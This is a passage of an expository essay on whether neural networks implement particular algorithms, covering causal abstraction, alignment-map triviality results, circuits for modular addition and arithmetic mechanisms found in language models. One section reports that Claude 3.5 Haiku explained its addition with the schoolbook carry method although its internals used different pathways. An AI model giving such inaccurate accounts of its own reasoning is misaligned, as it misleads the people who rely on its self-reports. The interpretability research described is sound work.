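A different algorithm for the matching task illustrates the proof. It copies the first object in one step and does everything else in the next. If the network's hidden layer has a different state for every input, the alignment map can recode the layer so that each new coordinate alone identifies the entire input. One of these coordinates can then stand for the copy of the first object, because that object is part of the input it identifies.

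Now we replace this coordinate with its value from another input. The coordinates then come from different inputs, in a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. The map can therefore convert this combination into any hidden-layer state that is not already in use. If the algorithm's answer for the combination is "yes", the map converts it into an unused state from which the later layers produce "yes". It does the same for every other combination. There are always enough unused states, because the hidden layer has uncountably many possible states and there are only countably many combinations.

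In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's output after each intervention. This is close to what Cummins called cheating, because the map itself performs much of the algorithm's computation.

Geiger and colleagues call this a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's because it still works under the requirements that ruled out the tea example. But it is much weaker in one respect, because Sutter and colleagues fix in advance how the inputs and outputs are read, and require the network to solve the task. A network trained to add therefore can't count as sorting lists. The theorem casts doubt on our answers about which algorithm the network uses, but not on which function it computes.

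The theorem also does not apply to every network. The hand-built ReLU network has the same hidden state for (0, 0, 1, 1) as for (1, 1, 1, 1), because that state records that the objects in each pair match but not what they are. No map, however complicated, could recover the first object from that layer, which rules out some algorithms. Sutter and colleagues prove that Transformers with random initial weights almost certainly discard no information, but their proof assumes exact real numbers, and a digital computer can represent only finitely many.

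### How hard the maps are to learn

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. Geiger and colleagues emphasise this point. They write that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions "strikingly difficult" to identify, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. The experiments by Sutter and colleagues don't quite support that description.

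Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of sixteen units on the matching task, where it reached more than 99% accuracy. They tested it against three algorithms:

- one checks both pairs and then compares the results, like the XNOR circuit;
- one checks only the left pair and then does the rest in a single step;
- one copies the first object and then does the rest in a single step.

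The score was interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. It was measured on examples not used to fit the map.

With linear maps, which were essentially rotations, the two algorithms that check pairs scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, made from ten-layer reversible networks, both scored nearly 100% in every layer. Only the algorithm that copies the first object stayed at around 50%, about chance, with both kinds of map. The researchers think their reversible networks were too small for this algorithm, because the first object's identity does seem to be present in the hidden layers. So the maps were easy to learn for two of the three algorithms, and the difficulty that Geiger and colleagues describe applies to the third.

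More worryingly, the most complex maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. The results for language models were even more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used openly available Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to supply the recipient's name in a story where, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm first records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and then picks the name that appears only once.

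Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. But non-linear maps gave a perfect score for models of every size when the models' weights were still random. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, while an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout, including before the first step.

An untrained model that cannot complete the story does not implement the algorithm even on Sutter and colleagues' own definition, which requires the two to give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. The perfect score therefore has to come from the map, which gradient descent trained to make the model's later layers produce the right name after each intervention. Researchers can check for this problem by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of a network. If the map scores as well there as on the trained network, the score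 is no evidence about what the network learned.

Linear maps did much better on this check. For the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Simple non-linear maps, with one or two layers, also reached a perfect score only as training went on. So training seems to make the relevant information easier to reach, even though a complex enough map could reach it from the start.

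The non-linear maps also failed on new names, scoring low when the test stories shared no names with the stories used to fit them. A map that had captured how the model tracks the order of names should have worked on new names too, so these maps had apparently learned something tied to particular names.

### More than one algorithm for one network

Even without complicated maps, several explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every test, more than one explanation met the usual criteria. Several circuits inside a network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network under interventions, and the same algorithm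 could match different parts of it.

Some of these answers may be compatible. The XNOR circuit and the algorithm that checks only the left pair both match the hand-built network, and they do not conflict, because the second is a less detailed version of the first. We would expect this from Seiller's account of algorithms.

But interventions can also fail to separate algorithms that do conflict, including the two that began this discussion. Take the network whose one intermediate unit, h, doubles the input, and whose output is h + 2. For an input of 3, h is 6 and the output is 8. If we replace h with its value for an input of 1, which is 2, the output falls to 4. The procedure that doubles first predicts this result. But so does the procedure that adds one first, if we read each value of h as standing for h/2 + 1, so that 6 stands for 4 and 2 stands for 2. With this reading, 2(x+1) matches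 the network after every possible intervention on h, without a rotation or a ten-layer map.

A recording of 6 is therefore evidence that the network doubles first only if we have already decided that the unit's value stands for the number 6. That choice is natural in a network this simple, where the next step visibly adds two. But in a trained network, the scale of a hidden unit is largely an accident of training, and nobody has specified which numbers its values stand for. The same problem arose with the gate that computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltage means "true".

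Interventions can still distinguish algorithms whose intermediate steps carry different information. Both 2x and x+1 determine x, so swapping one has the same effect as swapping the other. The result of comparing two objects does not determine what the objects were, so a network that passes on only the result responds differently to interventions than one that passes on the objects. Causal abstraction is therefore much more informative about whether a network compares each pair of objects separately than about whether it doubles a number before adding to it.

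*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation and, citing Méloux and colleagues, calls for further theory to complement it.

### Restricting the maps

The most common response is to permit only linear maps. Most work on language models already does so, on the assumption that networks store information along directions in a layer's activity. This restriction is reasonable because each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so information that a linear map can extract is also easy for the next layer to use. Information that takes ten more layers to extract may be present without affecting what the network does.

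Whether networks store information this way is an empirical question, and there are exceptions. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that a symbol's identity was stored in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. No linear map separates these when several symbols overlap. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained language model, though some features of these models, such as the days of the week, are laid out in a circle and need at least two dimensions.

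It would be circular to permit only linear maps and then cite the resulting matches as proof that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear view, but they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can compute part of the answer itself. They recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

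Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity. A powerful probe may memorise the answers, while a weak one may miss information that is present. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate was never settled, although it produced useful controls, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise.

Another restriction, which some philosophers favor, is that the mappings must pick out natural properties of the system. The labels on the tea fail this test, and a mapping that is just a long list of special cases surely fails it too. But it is hard to say what makes a property of a network natural. A rotation of a layer looks artificial if the natural parts are individual units, but harmless if the natural part is the whole layer.

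Others require the network's states to represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". For this to help, we need to know what an internal state represents before we know which algorithm the network uses. Geiger and colleagues set out three conditions, drawn from work by Harding, for a state to represent something:

- it carries information about that thing;
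- the system uses this information to do its task;
- it is possible for the state to be wrong.

The two units for the second pair in the hand-built network meet all three. They carry information about whether the pair matches, the output depends on them, and an intervention can make them indicate a difference where there is none. But we established this by working out the units' causal role, which is what the mapping to the circuit describes. If a state gets its content from its causal role, and a strange enough map can find almost any causal role in a network, appealing to content will not exclude the strange maps. A theory that based content on something else, such as the purpose for which training shaped the internal states, could exclude those maps, but we would first have to defend that theory.

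### Accepting the weak notion

Geiger and colleagues do not restrict the maps. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some recoding, however odd, and to ask separately which of these implementations explain anything. They rely on a widely held view of causal explanation, that explaining something means knowing what would happen if things were different and, at least in principle, how to control it. Even an odd recoding provides this, because for any change we want to make to the algorithm's variables, the map specifies a change to the network that has the right effect on the output.

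They test this against a second circuit for the matching task. It has a variable D₁, which records whether the first pair matches, and a variable D₂, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out, because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Replacing D₂ with whether D₁ and D₂ are equal is a reversible recoding, and under it the new circuit implements the original XNOR circuit.

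Intervening on the recoded circuit is awkward, however. To make it proceed as though the first pair matched, we have to hold D₁ at 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the third and fourth inputs. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that the second circuit does not really use the first one's algorithm. If a child solved the task the second way, we might hesitate to say that she had compared the two objects in the second pair. They attribute this intuition to our sense of what makes a good explanation. In their view, that depends largely on whether the explanation helps predict what the system will do with new inputs.

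This position is consistent, but it leaves unanswered most of what people want to know when they ask whether a network implements an algorithm. Under the weak notion and the theorem's assumptions, a network that gets every sum right implements every procedure for addition that fits inside it, so finding one of them adds nothing to what we knew from the outputs. We learn more when a match exists under a simple map that we chose in advance and that fails on an untrained copy of the network. The result for the trained matching network is interesting because a rotation was enough. Researchers should therefore report the kind of map they allowed along with the algorithm they found, since "the network implements A under a rotation" is a much stronger claim than "the network implements A under some map".

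### A network with one error

So far, the match between network and algorithm has been exact, or meant to be. Geiger and colleagues also consider a network that matches the XNOR circuit except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly, this network implements a modified circuit instead of the original, one whose variable for that pair has the same exception built in. If a better match makes a better account, we should prefer the modified circuit. But then the network never makes a mistake in its intermediate steps, because it carries out the modified algorithm correctly.

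They suggest two reasons why the original circuit might still explain more. The network may be part of a larger system that tends to correct the wrong answer, so that the original circuit is the standard the network is moving towards. Or the original circuit may be preferable because it is simpler. In either case, we can say that the network gave the wrong answer because it misrepresented the two objects as the same. We can't give this explanation with the modified circuit.

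Whether the appeal to simplicity works depends on how many objects there are. We can produce such an error in the hand-built ReLU network by deleting the fourth unit of its first hidden layer. The network then treats a third input of 0 and a fourth input of 1 as a match, and gives the wrong answer for 4 of its 16 possible inputs. But its rule for the second pair is now "match, unless the third input is 1 and the fourth is 0", which is a standard logical operation ("if … then") and no more complicated than checking for sameness. Nothing inside the network is evidence that it is a failed attempt at the XNOR circuit. With a hundred objects, there would be 10,000 possible second pairs, and a rule that got just one of them wrong would need a special clause for it. "It checks whether they are the same, and gets one pair wrong" would then be the better description, even though it is slightly less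 accurate.

Most real cases are of this second kind, where a simple algorithm fits a complicated network imperfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large language models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction, in which the algorithm only has to match the network to a suitable degree. *Causal Abstraction* defines this by measuring how far the network's states are from those the algorithm predicts, averaging over a chosen set of interventions, and setting a cutoff. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such measure. The damaged network scores 75% on it against the XNOR circuit if we test all sixteen inputs equally often, but would score 100% on a test that left out the one pair it gets wrong.

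## What has been found inside networks that do arithmetic

Arithmetic is good for testing claims about a network's algorithm because the target function is exact and people know several procedures for computing it. Researchers have found procedures that aren't taught in school both in small networks trained only on sums and in language models that learned addition from ordinary text.

### Adding on a circle

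Many of the small networks do modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number. For example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on all the others, and by the end it got nearly every answer right. This leaves little doubt about which function the network's answers match, but it doesn't show how the network computes them.

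According to Nanda and colleagues, it takes four steps:

1. It places each input on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is k/113 of a full turn. The network holds the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), the angle of the sum. The cosine, for example, is cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
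3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. It adds these cosines over all the circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The network they studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 50 + 80, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, 50 sits at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees. Their cosines are 0.34 and 0.85, and their sines are 0.94 and −0.53, so the cosine of the sum's angle is

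0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79.

This is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17 on this circle. But the angle for 25 is 35.0 degrees, so the two answers are hard to tell apart using this circle alone. The table shows how the other circles help. It gives all five equal weight, which is a simplification.

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
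| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues support this account with measurements and interventions. The formula in steps 3 and 4 explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all input pairs and possible answers. The hidden units' activity contains ten directions, two for each frequency, that closely track the cosine and sine of the sum's angle. When they removed these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.73). When they kept only these directions, the loss fell by half. The directions are linear readings of the hidden layer, so the objection to overly permissive maps is weak here.

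The network does better when researchers remove part of it, probably because training left some extra computation alongside the procedure that slightly distorts the scores without changing the answers. The learned function and the trigonometric formula are therefore not quite the same function, but they give the highest score to the same answer.

The weakest part of the account is step 2. The products of sines and cosines appear in the network, but a ReLU does not multiply, and Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the computation that produces them. This would not matter much to Cummins, for whom a system executes a program if it satisfies the steps in the right causal order. But the account does not explain how the network multiplies.

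*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) later reproduced the main result in models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. A small set of these wave-like components was enough to preserve the models' performance and necessary for it.

### From a list to a rule

The network started using circles partway through training. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had learned the answers to the pairs in that data, but its accuracy on all other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes, when it rose steeply. This delayed jump is called grokking.

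Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished network to study what happened during the delay. They measured how much the training loss rose when they removed the five frequencies from the network's scores, and how well the network did with those frequencies alone. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied more and more on the circles, although its answers stayed correct on the training pairs and poor on unseen pairs. After that, the remains of the memorised solution faded and the network came to answer the unseen pairs correctly. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a part of the training method that keeps shrinking the weights. The circular procedure needs smaller weights than a memorised list, and networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok.

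*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives much the same account. It adds an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. They predicted from this that a network could also lose its ability to generalise, for instance after further training on too few examples, and experiments confirmed it.

These stages are hard to reconcile with the view that a network's inputs and outputs determine what it implements. On its training pairs, the network gave the same correct answers after 2,000 passes and after 14,000, but the process producing them changed from something like a list to something like a rule. After 9,000 passes, the network contained most of an algorithm for modular addition but still got many unseen sums wrong, so it had a procedure for a function that its outputs did not yet match.

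### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that not all of them learned the same procedure. They call the procedure above the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. The other procedure, which they call the Pizza, also places the inputs on circles, but then takes the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle.

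A twelve-hour clock face shows why this works. The pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 8 and 5 all add up to 1 modulo 12, and the point halfway between the numbers in each pair lies on the line from half past twelve to half past six. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is on. It has to ignore which side of the centre the point is on, which it can do by taking an absolute value. ReLUs can do this easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication.

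The Pizza works poorly when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both halfway points are at the centre, where all the lines meet. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some pairs come close. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

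Both kinds of network can answer every sum correctly, so Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores behind the answers. If a network uses the Pizza, the correct answer's score should be multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, making it lower when the inputs are far apart on the circle. The Clock predicts no such dependence. They compared two networks:

| Test | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
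|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to each input (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| How little the correct score depends on a − b (0 = fully dependent) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |
| Procedure | Pizza | Clock |

The similarity is high for the Pizza because averaging treats both inputs alike. When the researchers left the first network with just one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between the inputs, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula only about 75%. Marr had suggested that different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, and the researchers tested the network's limits by removing circles.

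Much of this evidence comes from outputs, which can distinguish these networks because, like the two hand-built adding networks, they agree on which of the 59 scores is highest but not on the scores themselves. A tester who sees all the scores can therefore learn more about the circuit than one who sees only the answers, but still can't identify it exactly. Zhong and colleagues prove that a family of symmetric ways of combining the inputs would give scores with the same dependence on a − b. They use that dependence to identify the Pizza, so their label covers several circuits.

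Which procedure a network learned depended mainly on its design. Zhong and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the strength of attention, from constant attention at the weak end to ordinary attention at the strong end. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, and those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. The researchers' explanation is that attention provides a way to multiply, while wider networks have more capable linear layers, which favour the Pizza. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

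By a strict criterion, only about 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their inputs in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how those networks compute their answers for future work. The study therefore did not identify an algorithm in most of the networks, although all of them gave the right outputs.

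### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the first limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number below 91 that fits both results.

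This doesn't work for 113, which is prime, but the network in the worked example does something similar. Frequency 14 gives high scores to 17 and to numbers eight away from it, such as 9 and 25. Frequency 35 gives high scores to 17 and to numbers 42 away, such as 59 and 88. Of these numbers, only 17 scores highly on both. McCracken and colleagues call each of these high-scoring groups an "approximate coset". In the general procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, a network uses several frequencies to pick out groups that contain the answer, then combines them to single out the answer.

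They trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, on many moduli. In the first layer, nearly every unit's response to each input followed a simple wave. Replacing the units with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings, although later layers in Transformers needed a more complicated formula. Units from the Clock, from the Pizza and from networks without attention looked alike once they renumbered the inputs to allow for different frequencies. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in line with a theorem they prove about how many frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones.

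McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has suitable factors. With a modulus of 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66, but they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't. The units for both kinds of frequency behaved in much the same way, so the researchers moved to the approximate version.

Whether there is one algorithm or two depends on how finely we describe the networks:

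| Description | Do the Clock and the Pizza share it? |
|---|---|
| Returns the sum modulo 59 | Yes |
| Scores each possible answer on several circles and adds the scores | Yes |
| Multiplies the inputs' coordinates on each circle | Only the Clock |
| Averages the inputs' positions on each circle | Only the Pizza |

The two papers don't really contradict each other. In Seiller's terms, the Clock and the Pizza can both be more detailed versions of the same procedure, just as "double x, then add 2" and "add 1 to x, then double" are both more detailed versions of "return 2x+2". McCracken and colleagues make a similar comparison with a standard graph search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

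But a more abstract description is easier to satisfy. The proof that units pick out approximate cosets works for any unit that responds in a wave, so once we know that the units respond in waves, calling the groups approximate cosets adds little. The substantial finding is that units respond this way in so many kinds of network. This rules out a stored list of sums and the schoolbook method of carrying digits, both of which would also return the right sum. McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at Marr's computational level, but I think it fits better at his middle level, because it describes steps that another network with the same function might not take. They also say they don't know why networks with trainable inputs or extra layers use so few frequencies, and they wonder whether such networks learn something that everyone has missed.

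The evidence supports the view that small networks of this kind implement an algorithm for modular addition itself. If a network carried out the trigonometric steps perfectly, it would give the correct answer the highest score for every pair of inputs. The question is harder to settle for language models.

### Rules of thumb in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had special training in arithmetic for the study. The prompts were short problems in the four basic operations, such as "226 – 68 =".

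The researchers used interchange interventions to find which parts of the models mattered. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator together at the end of the prompt, and neurons in later layers produce the answer. When the researchers held everything else at its average activity, these parts kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. They call this figure "faithfulness", but it concerns only outputs, so it is weaker than faithfulness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

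About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get the right answers. Many of them responded to recognisable patterns. One neuron was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when it fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", each of which makes the right answer slightly more likely, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list.

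They tested this by switching neurons off. On average, removing one type of rule lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Removing several rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of rules that did not. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, they saw no sign that the mechanism had replaced an earlier one.

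A neuron counted as following a rule if more than 60% of the problems that activated it most matched the rule, so many of the matches are only approximate. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of rule, and they admit that the model's own categories may be different. These models read numbers of up to three digits as single units, which makes it hard for them to use the schoolbook method. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

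Whether a bag of rules is an algorithm depends partly on how many rules it needs. There are 501,501 additions in which both numbers and their sum are at most 1,000. Even if each of the 3,200 neurons had its own rule, there would be far fewer rules than sums. The lack of a fixed order doesn't disqualify the bag either, because the circular procedure also adds up scores from several sources in no particular order. But the circular procedure's five frequencies follow a single formula, while thousands of separate rules are not a succinct account unless something connects them.

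### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, think they have found a structure that unifies the rules. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix.

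On their account, the models add with a form of the Clock. For 36 + 59, adding 6 and 9 on the circle of 10 gives 5, and adding 36 and 59 on the circle of 100 gives 95. The models also need the line, because 95 and 195 sit at the same place on all four circles.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark took a problem the model could solve, changed its first number, and then restored the original number's internal state. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on average. Restoring only the nine components of the state that the helix describes still raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so a flexible fit alone doesn't explain the result.

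In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Layers 14 to 18 mainly build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. GPT-J solved 80% of the problems when the researchers left a selected 1% of the neurons unchanged and held the rest at their averages. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real values.

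Kantamneni and Tegmark report that they could not find out how the middle layers turn the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum, a question Nanda and colleagues also left open. In Llama, the helix of the sum had less influence on the answer than in the other models, and they suggest that the Clock may be one method among several.

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their conclusions conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and it does so using information from the circle of 10. A rule about ranges could come from the line or from the circle of 100. The studies do disagree about whether the model first builds a single representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, or whether many separate rules contribute to the answer directly. The evidence from layers 14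 to 18 favours a single representation in GPT-J, at least as part of what the model does. But nobody has explained how the model builds that representation, so the addition itself could consist of many separate rules.

It is also unclear whether the algorithm is for addition. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 3.1 98.0%. A perfect Clock with a precise enough line would get all of the roughly 1,950 sums that GPT-J got wrong. GPT-J may be carrying out a correct procedure with too much noise, or a different procedure that agrees with addition most of the time. Most of the experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because both teams ran their interventions on problems the model had already solved. However, Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 failures with 50 successes. More rules applied to the failures, but those rules gave the right answer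 slightly less support. That fits noise somewhat better than a missing step, though the sample is small. For GPT-J and Pythia, the safest description is that they use an algorithm for something close to addition, and that its outline is known.

As with the Clock and the Pizza, what a model learns depends on more than the function. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition developed circular representations of numbers when they had to write the answer in several parts, each of which was a sum modulo 1,000. When they could write the answer as a single unit, several strategies worked, and what the models learned varied with the training method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even to reason about cyclic concepts, where a clock would seem natural.

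### What Claude says about 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses attribution graphs, which trace how recognisable features of a model's activity influence one another and the output. The paper reports two parallel pathways. One roughly estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The model then combines the two to get 95.

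This procedure works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is 92, the only such number within five of it is 95. The estimate can be up to four too high or too low and the answer will still be right. The last digit is the remainder after dividing by 10, so the pathway that computes it resembles the circle of 10 in the other models, and the estimate corresponds to the line. The model has an algorithm for addition if the estimate is always close enough. If it is sometimes further off, the answer will be wrong by exactly ten, which would be a distinctive error to look for.

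When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude could have learned this explanation from the many texts in which people explain sums, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match what happened inside it. The schoolbook method and the two pathways both give 95, so the answer doesn't show which one Claude used. Lindsey and colleagues say their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the graph is still evidence about the process that produced the sum, whereas a separate process produced Claude's explanation.

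## Testing for an algorithm by how a network learns something new

Interventions can show that a network adds angles on a circle instead of looking up sums, but they cannot show whether the network with one intermediate unit doubles its input before adding. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have looked for other evidence in how a system learns. Two systems with identical outputs may respond differently to the same further training, perhaps because they used different procedures before it. A version of this idea arose in a dispute about how people know the rules of their language.

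### Rules that fit and rules that guide

A complicated set of equations describes how a cyclist rounds a corner, but the cyclist does not need to know the equations. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, this example raises the question of why we should say that speakers of English know its rules, when the rules might only describe what speakers do.

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if it conforms to the rule, but a rule guides people only if they know it and could state it. If two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they permit exactly the same sentences, a speaker's behaviour fits both or neither. Most speakers can't state either grammar, so neither guides them. Linguists who followed Noam Chomsky nevertheless held that one of the two could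 be the grammar a speaker really uses. Quine asked what evidence could favour that grammar, since the speaker's sentences could not.

Gareth Evans suggested some in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981). His example was a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald. We can describe the language with a hundred axioms, one for each sentence, or with twenty-one: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Each sentence has the same meaning under both descriptions.

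Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains how Evans thought a speaker could still fit one description better than the other. If the hundred axioms are right, the speaker has a hundred separate states, each responsible for understanding one sentence. If the shorter description is right, the speaker has twenty states, one for each word, and each helps to cause the understanding of ten sentences. (Evans counted no state for the rule of combination, presumably because knowing a name includes knowing how to combine it with a predicate.) Speakers with a state for each word should understand a new sentence once they have met its words in other sentences. If illness takes away their understanding of one sentence, they should also tend to lose others that share a word with it.

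The two hand-built adding networks differ in this way. Deleting one unit from the network with a hundred intermediate units makes it get one sum wrong. In the network with a single intermediate unit, deleting the weight for a first digit of 3 makes the network treat that digit as 0, so it gets all ten sums that begin with 3 wrong.

Evans did not think speakers believe the axioms. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief to protect their family or harm an enemy, while a rat that has learned to avoid the food can only avoid it. A speaker's grasp of the axiom for "a" is like the rat's state, because the speaker can use it only to understand sentences that contain "a". This makes the account easier to apply to networks, which can have such states whether or not they have beliefs.

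Wright objects that the evidence doesn't favour the shorter description as a theory of meaning. We could keep the hundred axioms and add the hypothesis that a single state of the brain contributes to understanding every sentence with "a" in it. This objection matters less for networks, because the hypothesis about causes is what we want to test. Wright also thinks Evans was wrong to treat neurophysiology as the final authority, since patterns of learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological theory we accepted. Martin Davies made the causal requirement more precise in 1987. On his account, whenever a theory derives the meanings of several sentences from one axiom, a single state must help explain why the speaker understands all of them.

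### Counting adjustments

Evans's test works because his two descriptions divide the language into different parts. Both steps of 2x+2 and of 2(x+1) apply to every input, so neither gives a reason to expect that a system could lose some answers and keep others. But the two procedures would give different results if one of the steps changed. If damage removed the doubling, a system that doubles first would return x+2, and one that adds first would return x+1. If retraining turned the doubling into quadrupling, they would return 4x+2 and 4(x+1), or 4x+4.

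Under Morrison's "learning aptitude definition", whether a network implements an algorithm depends on how many learning events it needs to acquire other input-output mappings. The table shows how many adjustments each procedure needs.

| Starting procedure | To reach 4x+2 | To reach 4x+4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x+2 | One (the first 2 becomes 4) | Two (both 2s become 4) |
| 2(x+1) | Two (2 becomes 4, and 1 becomes ½) | One (2 becomes 4) |
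| A stored list of four outputs | Four | Four |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4x+2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4x+4 faster. One that has memorised the list should be no faster at either. Morrison compares an algorithm's constants to knobs that the network has to turn. Morrison considers these knobs real, even though we can't easily find them among the weights because they emerge from the process that adjusts all the weights together.

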